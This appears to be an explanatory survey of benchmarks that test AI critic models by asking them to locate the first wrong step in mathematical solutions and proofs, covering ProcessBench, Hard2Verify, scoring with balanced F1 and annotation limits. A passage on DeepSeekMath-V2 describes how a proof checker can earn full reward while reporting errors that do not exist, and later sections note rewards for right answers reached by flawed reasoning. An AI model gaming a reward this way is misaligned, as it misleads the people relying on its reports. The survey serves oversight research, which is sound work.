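# Locating the first error in mathematical solutions as a test for AI critics

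## What a first-error label is and how a critic is scored against it

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work and reports what is wrong with it. Most critics are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, and much of the work they review is mathematical solutions, proofs and code written by other language models. Developers use critics to help human reviewers and to supply the training signal for the models that produce the work. Researchers also study critics as part of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check unaided. A critic is of little use for any of this if it overlooks mistakes or objects to sound work.

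Researchers can measure both faults with mathematical solutions. They split a solution into steps, and experts mark the first wrong step with a first-error label. A critic then reads the solution without the label and is scored on whether its answer matches the experts'.

### Why critics need known answers

Critiques are hard to grade when the true faults are unknown. A person reading a model's critique may be unable to tell whether an obscure objection is correct, and may miss the same problem the critic missed. For these reasons, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code from ChatGPT and describe each one. They used this code to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that comments on code. Raters could check a critique against a known bug, and they agreed with one another more often when they had its description.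 The planted bugs helped raters see what a critique had missed, but not whether its other complaints were true. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs, but they also contained more nitpicks and reported more bugs that did not exist.

A training scheme that rewards a critic for finding errors may also reward it for inventing them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen even when experts have graded the proofs. Its proof-checking model gave each proof a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1 and received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because of a gap in its induction. A model that also gives it 0, but reports a nonexistent algebra slip, still earns the full reward of 1. To address this, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, a second check on whether the problems a critic reports exist.

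A label that gives the location of the error also helps catch critics that object to an imaginary error, since they will usually point to the wrong step. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) graded models on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, first on the verdict alone and then also on whether the location and reasons they gave agreed with an expert's analysis. Average accuracy on the invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points under the fuller grading. A location label would miss some of these failures, because a critic can name the right step for the wrong reason and still get full marks.

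### The task

Later studies borrow the form of the test from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions with expert labels. The critic receives a problem P and a solution S = {s₀, …, sₙ₋₁} and must output an index i from {−1, 0, …, n−1}. An output of −1 means every step is correct, and any other value means the earliest error is in step sᵢ. Steps are usually paragraphs and are numbered from 0, so a label of 2 refers to the third paragraph.

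Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to look for roughly four sorts of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands a mathematical notion or the problem itself
- completeness errors, where a condition, constraint or justification that the solution needs is missing

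The list was open. Annotators relied on their own expertise and did not have to record the type.

Studies differ on whether an incomplete justification counts as an error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, ran a version of the test on physics problems with a narrower rule. Their first error is the earliest step that asserts something false about the question, the physics or mathematics involved, or what the solution said before. A plausible claim without a proof does not count. Nor does an approach that the solution tries and then drops, unless it includes a false claim. If a solution leaves a necessary lemma unproved in step 2 and adds two numbers wrongly in step 5, its label is 2 under the ProcessBench rule and 5 under the physics rule, so a critic that answers 2 would be correct only under the ProcessBench rule.

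### A worked example

One ProcessBench problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model wrote the following solution.

- Paragraph 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Paragraph 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Paragraph 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Paragraph 3: cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28, which is wrong. The identity in paragraph 2 lacks a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Cos 208° is about −0.883, and cos 28° is about +0.883. The solution needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208 into 152, the right answer. The experts' label is 2.

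Paragraph 3 shows why the labelling stops at the first error. It correctly applies a true identity, but to a value that should never have appeared. One expert could call the paragraph right because the algebra is valid, and another could call it wrong because it says something false about the original problem. Zheng and colleagues ask only about the earliest error because of this ambiguity. In their example, a step finds x = 2 where x should be 3, and every later line may then follow the rules of algebra and still be worthless.

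A benchmark can settle the ambiguity by adopting a rule. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of proofs and solutions from recent mathematical olympiads, experts marked every step and counted a step as wrong if it derived from an earlier mistake. Paragraph 3 is wrong by that rule. The first error is paragraph 2 under either rule, which is much of the label's appeal.

A first-error label also gives more information than a verdict on the whole solution, for little extra work. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared training a model to grade solutions with feedback on the final answer only and with feedback on each step. The step feedback stopped at the first incorrect step. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback carry the same information, but for a flawed one, the step feedback adds the location of one mistake. The paper also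 notes that, without an answer key, annotators have to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

Kong and colleagues object that the first error in a proof is not always the one that invalidates it. Proofs by language models often contain small slips, such as a wrong symbol, before a more serious error, and an annotator who stops at the slip misses the serious error. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and record the positions of the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument, and of the recoverable errors, which a minor correction can repair. Yeadon and colleagues defend labelling only the first error, arguing that choosing the step most responsible for a failure requires a second, less reliable judgement. In a short calculation such as the cosine problem, the first error is also the fatal one, so the choice of label hardly matters.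 In a proof of several pages, the two can easily be far apart, and Kong and colleagues' approach is better.

People often disagree about which step contains the first error. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently marked the same 18 physics solutions. Two annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 86% of the time, but on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. The annotators had not yet settled how to treat exploratory reasoning, which caused the most disagreement, so the pilot probably understates the agreement a mature procedure would achieve. In the main study, human experts and a separate panel of language models named the same step in only 51% of the solutions where both named one, against about 15% by chance. The lead author settled the rest. When a critic misses the label on a hard problem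 by one step, a competent person might have chosen the same step.

### Process reward models and generative critics

One of the two kinds of model tested this way is the process reward model (PRM), which scores each step for correctness without giving reasons. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on steps that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral, and it learned to predict after each step whether that step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct.

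Researchers get a first-error index from a PRM by choosing a threshold and taking the first step that scores below it. The threshold affects whether the model reports an error and at which step. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 puts the first error at index 3, and a threshold of 0.7 puts it at index 2. For the PRMs that output a plain score, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on their easiest problems and kept it for the harder ones.

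A generative critic writes out its checking before it gives a verdict or a step number, and it needs no special training. The ProcessBench prompt, which *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints, tells a general language model to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the index of the earliest error, or −1 if it finds none. On the cosine problem, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview accepted paragraphs 0 and 1, then tested the identity in paragraph 2 at 30°. Since cos 150° is −√3/2 and cos 30° is +√3/2, the identity failed, and the model returned 2. A person can follow and check that argument, which isn't possible with a bare score of 0.3.

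### Over-flagging, under-flagging and mislocation

A critic can fail by reporting an error in a correct solution (over-flagging), by passing a flawed solution (under-flagging), or by recognizing that a solution is flawed but naming the wrong step (mislocation). *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls these over-critical mistakes, under-critical mistakes and inaccurate step identification.

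These examples come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acting as a critic on ProcessBench. In a problem about bandages, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The critic repeated the solution's arithmetic without redoing it and accepted the step. In another problem, the solution gave a 4-by-5-yard rectangle a length of 4 and a width of 5. The critic rejected the step over which side was the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way.

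Zhou and colleagues place over-flagging and under-flagging on a single scale called strictness, a critic's general readiness to reject. A critic can mislocate an error by being either too strict or too lenient. Yeadon and colleagues sort the outcomes on flawed solutions into early, exact, late and missed. A critic flags early when it objects to a sound step, and late when it accepts the real error and objects to something after it. In the cosine problem, a critic that returned 0 would be too harsh on paragraph 0, and one that returned 3 would be too lenient on paragraph 2. Making a critic stricter could therefore turn some late flags into exact ones and some exact flags into early ones.

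### Balanced F1

Two rates summarise a critic's performance. Error accuracy is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the first wrong step. Correct accuracy is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. The usual headline score is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × error accuracy × correct accuracy ÷ (error accuracy + correct accuracy)

Suppose a critic reads 100 flawed solutions and 100 correct ones. Among the flawed solutions, it identifies the first error in 55, picks a different step in 25 and accepts 20 as correct. It accepts 70 of the correct solutions and reports an error in the other 30. Its error accuracy is 55 and its correct accuracy is 70, so its balanced F1 is 2 × 55 × 70 ÷ (55 + 70) = 61.6. The 25 solutions where it picked a different step don't count toward error accuracy. If flagging any step in a flawed solution were enough, its error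 accuracy would be 80 and its balanced F1 would be 74.7.

A critic that flags nothing has a correct accuracy of 100 and an error accuracy of 0, so its balanced F1 is 0. A critic that flags every solution also scores 0, however well it locates the real errors. The ordinary average of the two rates, which several studies report as balanced accuracy, would give the critic that flags nothing a 50, even though it finds no errors. Real models come close to these scores. Pandit and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a balanced accuracy of 49.44 on their first-error task and a balanced F1 of 2.50, which means it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in little more than 1% of the flawed ones.

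Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score of a random guesser. That suits a yes-or-no verdict but is too high when the critic must also locate the error. A critic that flags a random half of all solutions, and picks one of ten steps at random in each, would have an error accuracy of 5 and a correct accuracy of 50, for a balanced F1 of about 9.

The name F1 usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are justified) and recall (the share of flawed cases that get a flag). Unlike balanced F1, precision depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. Zheng and colleagues called the balanced measure simply "F1"; Pandit and colleagues added "balanced" to prevent confusion. Balanced F1 doesn't show whether a critic flags too much or too little, so readers need both accuracies as well. A critic with an error accuracy of 70 and a correct accuracy of 55 scores the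 same 61.6 as the invented critic above, but it wrongly flags 45 of every 100 correct solutions instead of 30.

### What counts as a positive

Papers disagree on which class is "positive", and so "false positive" can mean opposite things.

| Study | Positive class | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, Shao and colleagues | a correct solution or proof | a flawed one that the critic accepts |
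| Yeadon and colleagues | a solution with an error | a correct one that the critic flags |
| Lightman and colleagues, on automatic answer checks | a solution with the right final answer | one that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning |

The invented critic's false positive rate is 20% if a false positive is a flawed solution that it passes, 45% if flawed solutions where it marks the wrong step also count, and 30% if a false positive is a correct solution that it flags. The sections below therefore specify whether each figure is for flawed solutions passed or correct solutions flagged.

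## Solutions with a final answer, marked by human experts

Solutions are easiest to collect for problems with one known result, such as a number or a formula. Software can compare each result with an answer key, so researchers can assemble a balanced mix of right and wrong answers before any expert reads them. ProcessBench is the standard set of this kind. Zheng and colleagues released it in December 2024 and published it at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

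Zheng and colleagues wanted many natural errors in solutions to hard problems. Earlier sets were easier or smaller. MR-GSM8K tests whether a model can judge solutions to grade-school problems, name the first wrong step and explain the mistake. BIG-Bench Mistake marks the first mistake in step-by-step answers to reasoning tasks such as sorting words. MathCheck-GSM has 516 grade-school test cases with artificial errors. PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human step labels, has only 90 complete solutions in its test data, because the others stop at the first error.

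### Building ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both harder, with many olympiad problems). Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Eight are from Alibaba's Qwen family, which the benchmark's creators develop, and four are from Meta's Llama family. For the two olympiad sets, they dropped the four least accurate models.

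Models divide their solutions into paragraphs differently. Some start a new paragraph for every line of algebra, while others put several stages of an argument into one. To make the paragraphs more comparable, the team removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to add new paragraph breaks without changing the content. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

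The same model then checked the final answers against the answer key. The team sampled 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong answers for GSM8K, and 500 of each for the other three sets.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam and a tutorial, but many hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. The team therefore gave them the reference solution and answer, but still told them to check every step.

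Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed on the first error, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth until three gave the same label. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because five experts could not produce three matching labels. It also removed the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error the experts could find.

| Problem set | Flawed | Fully correct | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed (flawed / correct) |
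|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 66.7% / 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 59.4% / 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 52.8% / 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 47.8% / 80.1% |

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Half of the solutions have the right final answer, but far fewer are correct throughout. On Omni-MATH, the experts found an error in 259 of the 500 solutions with a right answer. Across the four sets, they found errors in 521 of 1,700 such solutions, or 31%. A solution can reach the right answer by an invalid step, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

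The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. The exact percentages apply only to the solutions in this sample of open models from 2024 that remained after the discards. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same pattern when they hand-checked right-answer solutions from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

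Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are a problem for any training method that rewards only the final answer, because they earn the full reward. *PRIME* (2026) compares models rewarded only for the right answer with models that also had to pass a check that their reasoning was consistent. The reasoning check raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.12% to 41.70%, and of a 14-billion-parameter model from 43.15% to 47.07%. The paper attributes the gain to fewer rewards for lucky guesses. That is plausible, although the accuracy figures alone don't show how many lucky guesses the answer-only method had rewarded.

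Right answers reached by bad reasoning also distort a common test of process reward models (PRMs). In a Best-of-8 test, a model writes eight solutions, the PRM picks one, and researchers check whether its final answer is right. A PRM can therefore score lower because it correctly marks down a solution with a right answer but bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on human step labels with one trained on automatic labels, which depend on whether a step can still lead to the right answer. The one trained on automatic labels did slightly better in the Best-of-8 test, at 65.9% against 64.9%, but much worse on ProcessBench, with a balanced F1 of 40.1 against 56.5.

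They then tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. Math-Shepherd, an open PRM trained on automatic labels, located the first error in 13.9% of cases on average. The PRM trained on human labels did so in 38.2%, and the best PRM, which has 72 billion parameters, did so in 58.1%. These averages give the four problem sets equal weight, although only seven of the solutions come from GSM8K.

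A critic can also be wrong when it objects to a solution with a right answer. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert reviewed 15 objections that a language model had raised to such solutions, and only 7 pointed to real errors. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate. The study also found that the model and an automatic arithmetic check together caught only 36% of the flawed steps in right-answer solutions.

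### The scores in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs and a range of general language models that they prompted to act as critics. They computed balanced F1 on each problem set and averaged the four results, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5, GPT-4o 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and o1-mini 87.9. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

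The gap between QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o comes from an uneven comparison. Open models read each solution eight times, and the most common answer counted. GPT-4o read it once, using greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next word. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 with eight readings, but its four scores average 49.1 under greedy decoding, well below GPT-4o's 61.9. Greedy decoding may not suit a reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-72B, a general model, eight readings raised the average only from 58.5 to 61.2.

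### Who flags too much and who flags too little

The table gives error accuracy, then correct accuracy, on the easiest and hardest problem sets.

| Critic | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 55.7 / 68.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 45.2 / 65.6 | 61.9 |
| PRM tuned on human labels | 53.1 / 95.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |
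| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 49.8 / 96.9 | 19.0 / 96.3 | 45.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 / 82.9 | 14.0 / 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 / 6.2 | 32.0 / 0.8 | 5.1 |

On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B reported an error in 239 of the 241 correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialised for mathematics, wrongly flagged only 9 of them, but it located the error in fewer than one in five flawed solutions. It probably accepts most solutions as correct, but the table can't show exactly how often it accepts flawed ones, because error accuracy also falls when a critic flags a flawed solution but puts the error in the wrong place.

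Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless has a higher error accuracy on Omni-MATH than Qwen2.5-Math-72B and even the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 28.2. One likely reason is that most errors come early, in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH and in steps 1 to 5 on the olympiad sets. A critic that always objects to an early step will therefore sometimes pick the right one.

Larger models improved mainly by flagging fewer correct solutions as wrong. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 28.6% of correct solutions and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90.9%, while the share of errors located rose only from 26.2% to 36.6%. Balanced F1 rose from 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B to 43.0 for Llama-3.3-70B, although the larger model located slightly fewer errors. Not all small models flag too many solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 98.3% of correct Omni-MATH solutions and located 0.9% of the errors.

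Critics failed in different ways on harder problems. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview rarely flagged correct solutions on GSM8K, but they wrongly flagged about a third of correct solutions on Omni-MATH and more than 40% on OlympiadBench. Llama-3.3-70B still accepted 90.5% of correct solutions on Omni-MATH, but its error accuracy fell from 72.5% on GSM8K to 28.2%.

From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the error accuracy of the PRM tuned on human labels also fell sharply, from 53.1 to 29.8, while its correct accuracy fell less, from 95.3 to 86.3. Zheng and colleagues trained it on PRM800K, which covers only MATH problems, and removed any problem that also appears in ProcessBench. It still beat every other PRM in the study, the best of which had an average balanced F1 of 42.1. Skywork-PRM-7B got worse on both accuracy measures. The team had set its threshold on GSM8K, but even the best possible threshold for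 Omni-MATH would have raised its balanced F1 only from 21.0 to 23.1.

### Scores since 2024

In January 2025, the Qwen team released two stronger PRMs, described by Zhang and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.5 and the 72-billion-parameter version 78.3. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to decide whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency before scoring it. It reached 69.5 with about a third of the data used to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

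*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter critic and 74.3 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller one ties with GenPRM-7B, an earlier critic that also writes out its reasoning. The GPRM critics judge each step using the whole solution and their own verdicts on earlier steps, whereas an ordinary PRM sees only the text up to that step. In the team's tests, a version without the later steps named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. Adding them cut this to 15.7%, largely because the critic stopped treating exploratory detours as errors.

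The newer critics are better at finding errors in hard solutions, but no better at accepting correct ones. On Omni-MATH, the larger GPRM located 72.5% of first errors, compared with 29.8% for the PRM tuned on human labels in 2024. It also wrongly flagged 21.7% of correct solutions, compared with 13.7% for the PRM. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar tradeoff, locating 64.8% of first errors and wrongly flagging 21.2% of correct solutions.

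None of these scores comes close to o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024, which is still the highest in GPRM's comparison. That comparison leaves out the 78.3 of the large Qwen PRM and every OpenAI model newer than o1-mini, so it shows how small specialised critics have progressed but gives little evidence about the best general models of 2026, which may well do better. Zhou and colleagues point out that general models have been improving so quickly that trained critics go out of date, and that Qwen3 models already outperform much larger PRMs.

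### What the scores cannot show

The labels are least certain for the hardest problems. The first three experts agreed on 66.7% of the flawed solutions from GSM8K and 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH. For another 26.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, two of the five experts disagreed with the final label. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems.

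The agreement figures give a rough estimate of how a single annotator would score. If the first three experts all agreed, each matches the label. If agreement took four experts, three of the four match it, and if it took five, three of the five do. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, that gives an error accuracy of 47.8 + 0.75 × 25.6 + 0.6 × 26.6, or about 83. The same calculation on all the sets gives an average balanced F1 of about 91. These estimates are too high, because each annotator's vote helped to set the label and the data exclude the worst disagreements. The annotators also had the reference solutions, which the critics did not. So o1-mini was already close to a single expert in 2024, and small differences between critics that score around 90 probably mean little.

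Zheng and colleagues note that the discarded solutions may have been among the most difficult, and may have been too hard for their annotators to judge. If so, the benchmark is missing many of the errors that experts can't reliably find, where a critic would be most useful.

The solutions also come from fairly weak models. Even the strongest, such as Qwen2.5-72B, are well behind current systems, and for this reason Pandit and colleagues later built Hard2Verify from solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhou and colleagues note that critics trained on older models' solutions generalise poorly to newer models, and that weaker critics tend to overrate the solutions of stronger models. A critic that catches a small Llama model's errors may well miss the more convincing errors of a stronger system.

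Newer models often notice a mistake and correct it a few steps later, but a first-error label gives no credit for the repair. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that treat everything after the first error as invalid. Its PRM estimates the probability that each step breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier error. If the reasoning has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and the next step has a 0.1 chance of breaking it and a 0.5 chance of repairing it, the new chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. With repair switched off, the PRM's score on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 64.5. The loss was larger, 3.3 points, when the PRM guided a model's search for a solution. Because ProcessBench labels only the first error, it is a poor test of whether a critic recognises a repair.

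Finally, a critic can do well by solving the problem itself. If its answer differs from the solution's, that signals an error, and the critic can look for the first line where the two solutions differ. In ProcessBench, this shortcut works for the 1,700 of 2,221 flawed solutions (77%) that have a wrong final answer. The share is 97% on GSM8K and 66% on Omni-MATH. The problems come from public test sets, so a newer model may also have seen the answers in training.

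The benchmark doesn't show how much critics rely on solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Pala and colleagues cite evidence that models that are better at solving problems also make better PRMs, and they chose their starting model accordingly. But solving skill isn't enough, since the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B averaged 45.5 as a critic and the general Qwen2.5-72B averaged 61.2. The 521 flawed solutions with right answers offer a partial check, because comparing answers doesn't help a critic find their errors. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained located 64.5% of the errors in those from Omni-MATH, almost the same as its 64.8% across all flawed solutions in that set. On OlympiadBench the figures were 62.7% and 67.9%. A PRM of this kind judges each step without working out an answer first, so it has little opportunity to compare answers.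 A generative critic can do so, and the same analysis of o1-mini or its successors would show whether they do.

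## Proofs marked step by step

A critic has to judge whether each step of a proof is true and justified, because it can't check a proof by comparing answers. If the problem is to prove that √2 is irrational, every solution ends with the same conclusion, and a flawed proof differs from a sound one only in the steps before it.

A false claim in a proof can be hard to notice because everything after it may follow correctly. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes such proofs as locally valid but globally unsound. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language, would catch the false claim. But most proofs are written in ordinary prose, and translating research mathematics into a formal language can take experts months or years, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey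 and colleagues, 2026).

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by choosing problems with final answers. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, even though they were studying the quality of proofs, because they wanted to avoid the known biases of AI judges and the cost of using the strongest models to check every proof.

### How Hard2Verify was made

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify in October 2025. They collected 80 problems published since 2024 by ten mathematics competitions. Nearly half came from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the rest came from contests such as the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to every problem without web search or code. After the team removed badly formed solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860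 steps in total. About 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended problems, which have no short answer to compare.

The marking took more than 500 hours. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution and 63 minutes reviewing it. Each solution went through one round of grading and three rounds of review. Annotators had the official solutions and could use mathematical software and language models.

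A step counted as correct only if its calculations were right, it followed from earlier correct steps, and any theorem it used applied there. Annotators accepted a remark such as "the other case is similar" only if they confirmed that the same argument worked in that case.

Omissions needed a special rule because a missing case has no sentence to mark. Suppose a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but covers only the integers among the positive numbers. The annotators would mark the step that draws the conclusion for positive numbers. To find that error, a critic has to notice that the proof skipped the positive numbers that aren't integers.

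By these standards, 780 of the 1,860 steps were wrong. The paper's accuracies correspond to only 42 fully correct solutions and 158 flawed ones. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

### Results on three tasks

Hard2Verify sets critics three tasks:

- judge every step as right or wrong
- judge the whole solution, which counts as correct only if every step is
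- name the first error, as in ProcessBench

The team tested 29 models. This table gives results for seven of them.

| Critic | Correct steps passed (%) | Wrong steps flagged (%) | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, whole solution | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
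| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Weak critics accept most wrong steps. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 86% and 90% of them, along with more than 98% of the correct steps. Critics rank roughly by how well they solve hard problems themselves. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a certain level of solving ability before it can check proofs at all.

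The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Harder problems explain part of the drop, but the model also did much better on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench. It located 64.8% of first errors and passed 78.8% of correct solutions on Omni-MATH, compared with 28.0% and 55.6% on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify also uses solutions written by stronger models and a stricter standard of justification, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moving from answers to proofs.

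This PRM missed most wrong steps and still rejected many correct solutions. Solutions average about nine steps, and one false alarm is enough to reject a correct one. If a critic wrongly flags one correct step in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it passes a correct nine-step solution only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The PRM passed 55.6% of correct solutions, but that figure is uncertain because the sample was probably small. Its percentages fit 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions, which suggests that the team scored PRMs only on the 100 solutions it hadn't used to set their thresholds.

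Longer reasoning helped the generative critics. The balanced F1 on steps of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort readings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference. Pandit and colleagues think this is because each step depends on the ones before it, so a critic gains more from careful reasoning than from repeated quick readings.

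### Judging steps and naming the first error

GPT-5 scored 85.8 on judging steps and 69.7 on naming the first error. The scoring explains some of the gap. Suppose a ten-step proof has its first error in step 4, and steps 4 to 9 are all wrong under the benchmark's rule. A critic that accepts step 4 and flags steps 5 to 9 judges nine of the ten steps correctly. It also correctly rejects the solution, but gets no credit for finding the first error.

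GPT-5's main weakness on proofs is misplacing the first error. When it judged every step, it flagged at least one in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but when asked directly for the first error, it named the right step in only 99.

The wording of the task accounts for some of the difference between those two counts. A critic can be asked for the index of the first error, or it can judge every step, and the first one it marks wrong is taken as the first error. Pandit and colleagues compared the two approaches for 23 models. GPT-5's balanced F1 on the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when they used its step judgements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Twelve of the 23 models improved and eleven got worse. The strongest models gained most consistently, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. They suspect that judging each step forces a model to inspect it more closely,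 which helps only if the model can judge it well.

Asking directly for the first error also made some critics reject more of the correct solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 8 of the 42 correct solutions when it judged every step, but 20 when asked for the first error. For gpt-oss-20B, the number rose from 4 to 20. In the direct prompt, the instruction to "identify the first incorrect step" comes before the option to answer that there is none, which may bias some models toward reporting an error.

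### A gap that the critic accepted

Pandit and colleagues looked at several disagreements between the human annotators and the critic, Seed-OSS-36B, which repeatedly accepted claims that the proof hadn't fully justified. In a solution to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at one point, then treated them as equal everywhere. This doesn't follow, since x² and x, for example, are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. The annotators objected that the equality was "not a polynomial identity, so coefficients need not match". The critic accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation.

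The inference in that step can fail even if every calculation is correct. A critic that only checks the algebra for consistency could easily accept the step, especially if it expects the equality to hold. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that split a problem into cases and omitted one.

### Critics that judge their own model's work

Critics might be too lenient towards proofs from the same model, because they share the writer's mistaken beliefs or find its style convincing. In an early example from the blog Lemmata, OpenAI's o3-mini-high tried a Putnam problem and wrongly extended an argument valid for n ≥ 3 to n = 2. The same model gave this proof full marks in four fresh conversations, while DeepSeek's R1 found the error in two of four attempts. R1 then gave its own thinly argued proof near-perfect marks four times, and o3-mini-high objected to it four times. This evidence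 comes from only two proofs.

Larger studies find a weaker or less certain effect. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), every model except Qwen3-235B judged its own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. The paper takes this as evidence that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. But a model could also be less accurate because it rejected more of its own valid proofs, so the accuracy figures alone don't show that models are lenient towards their own work.

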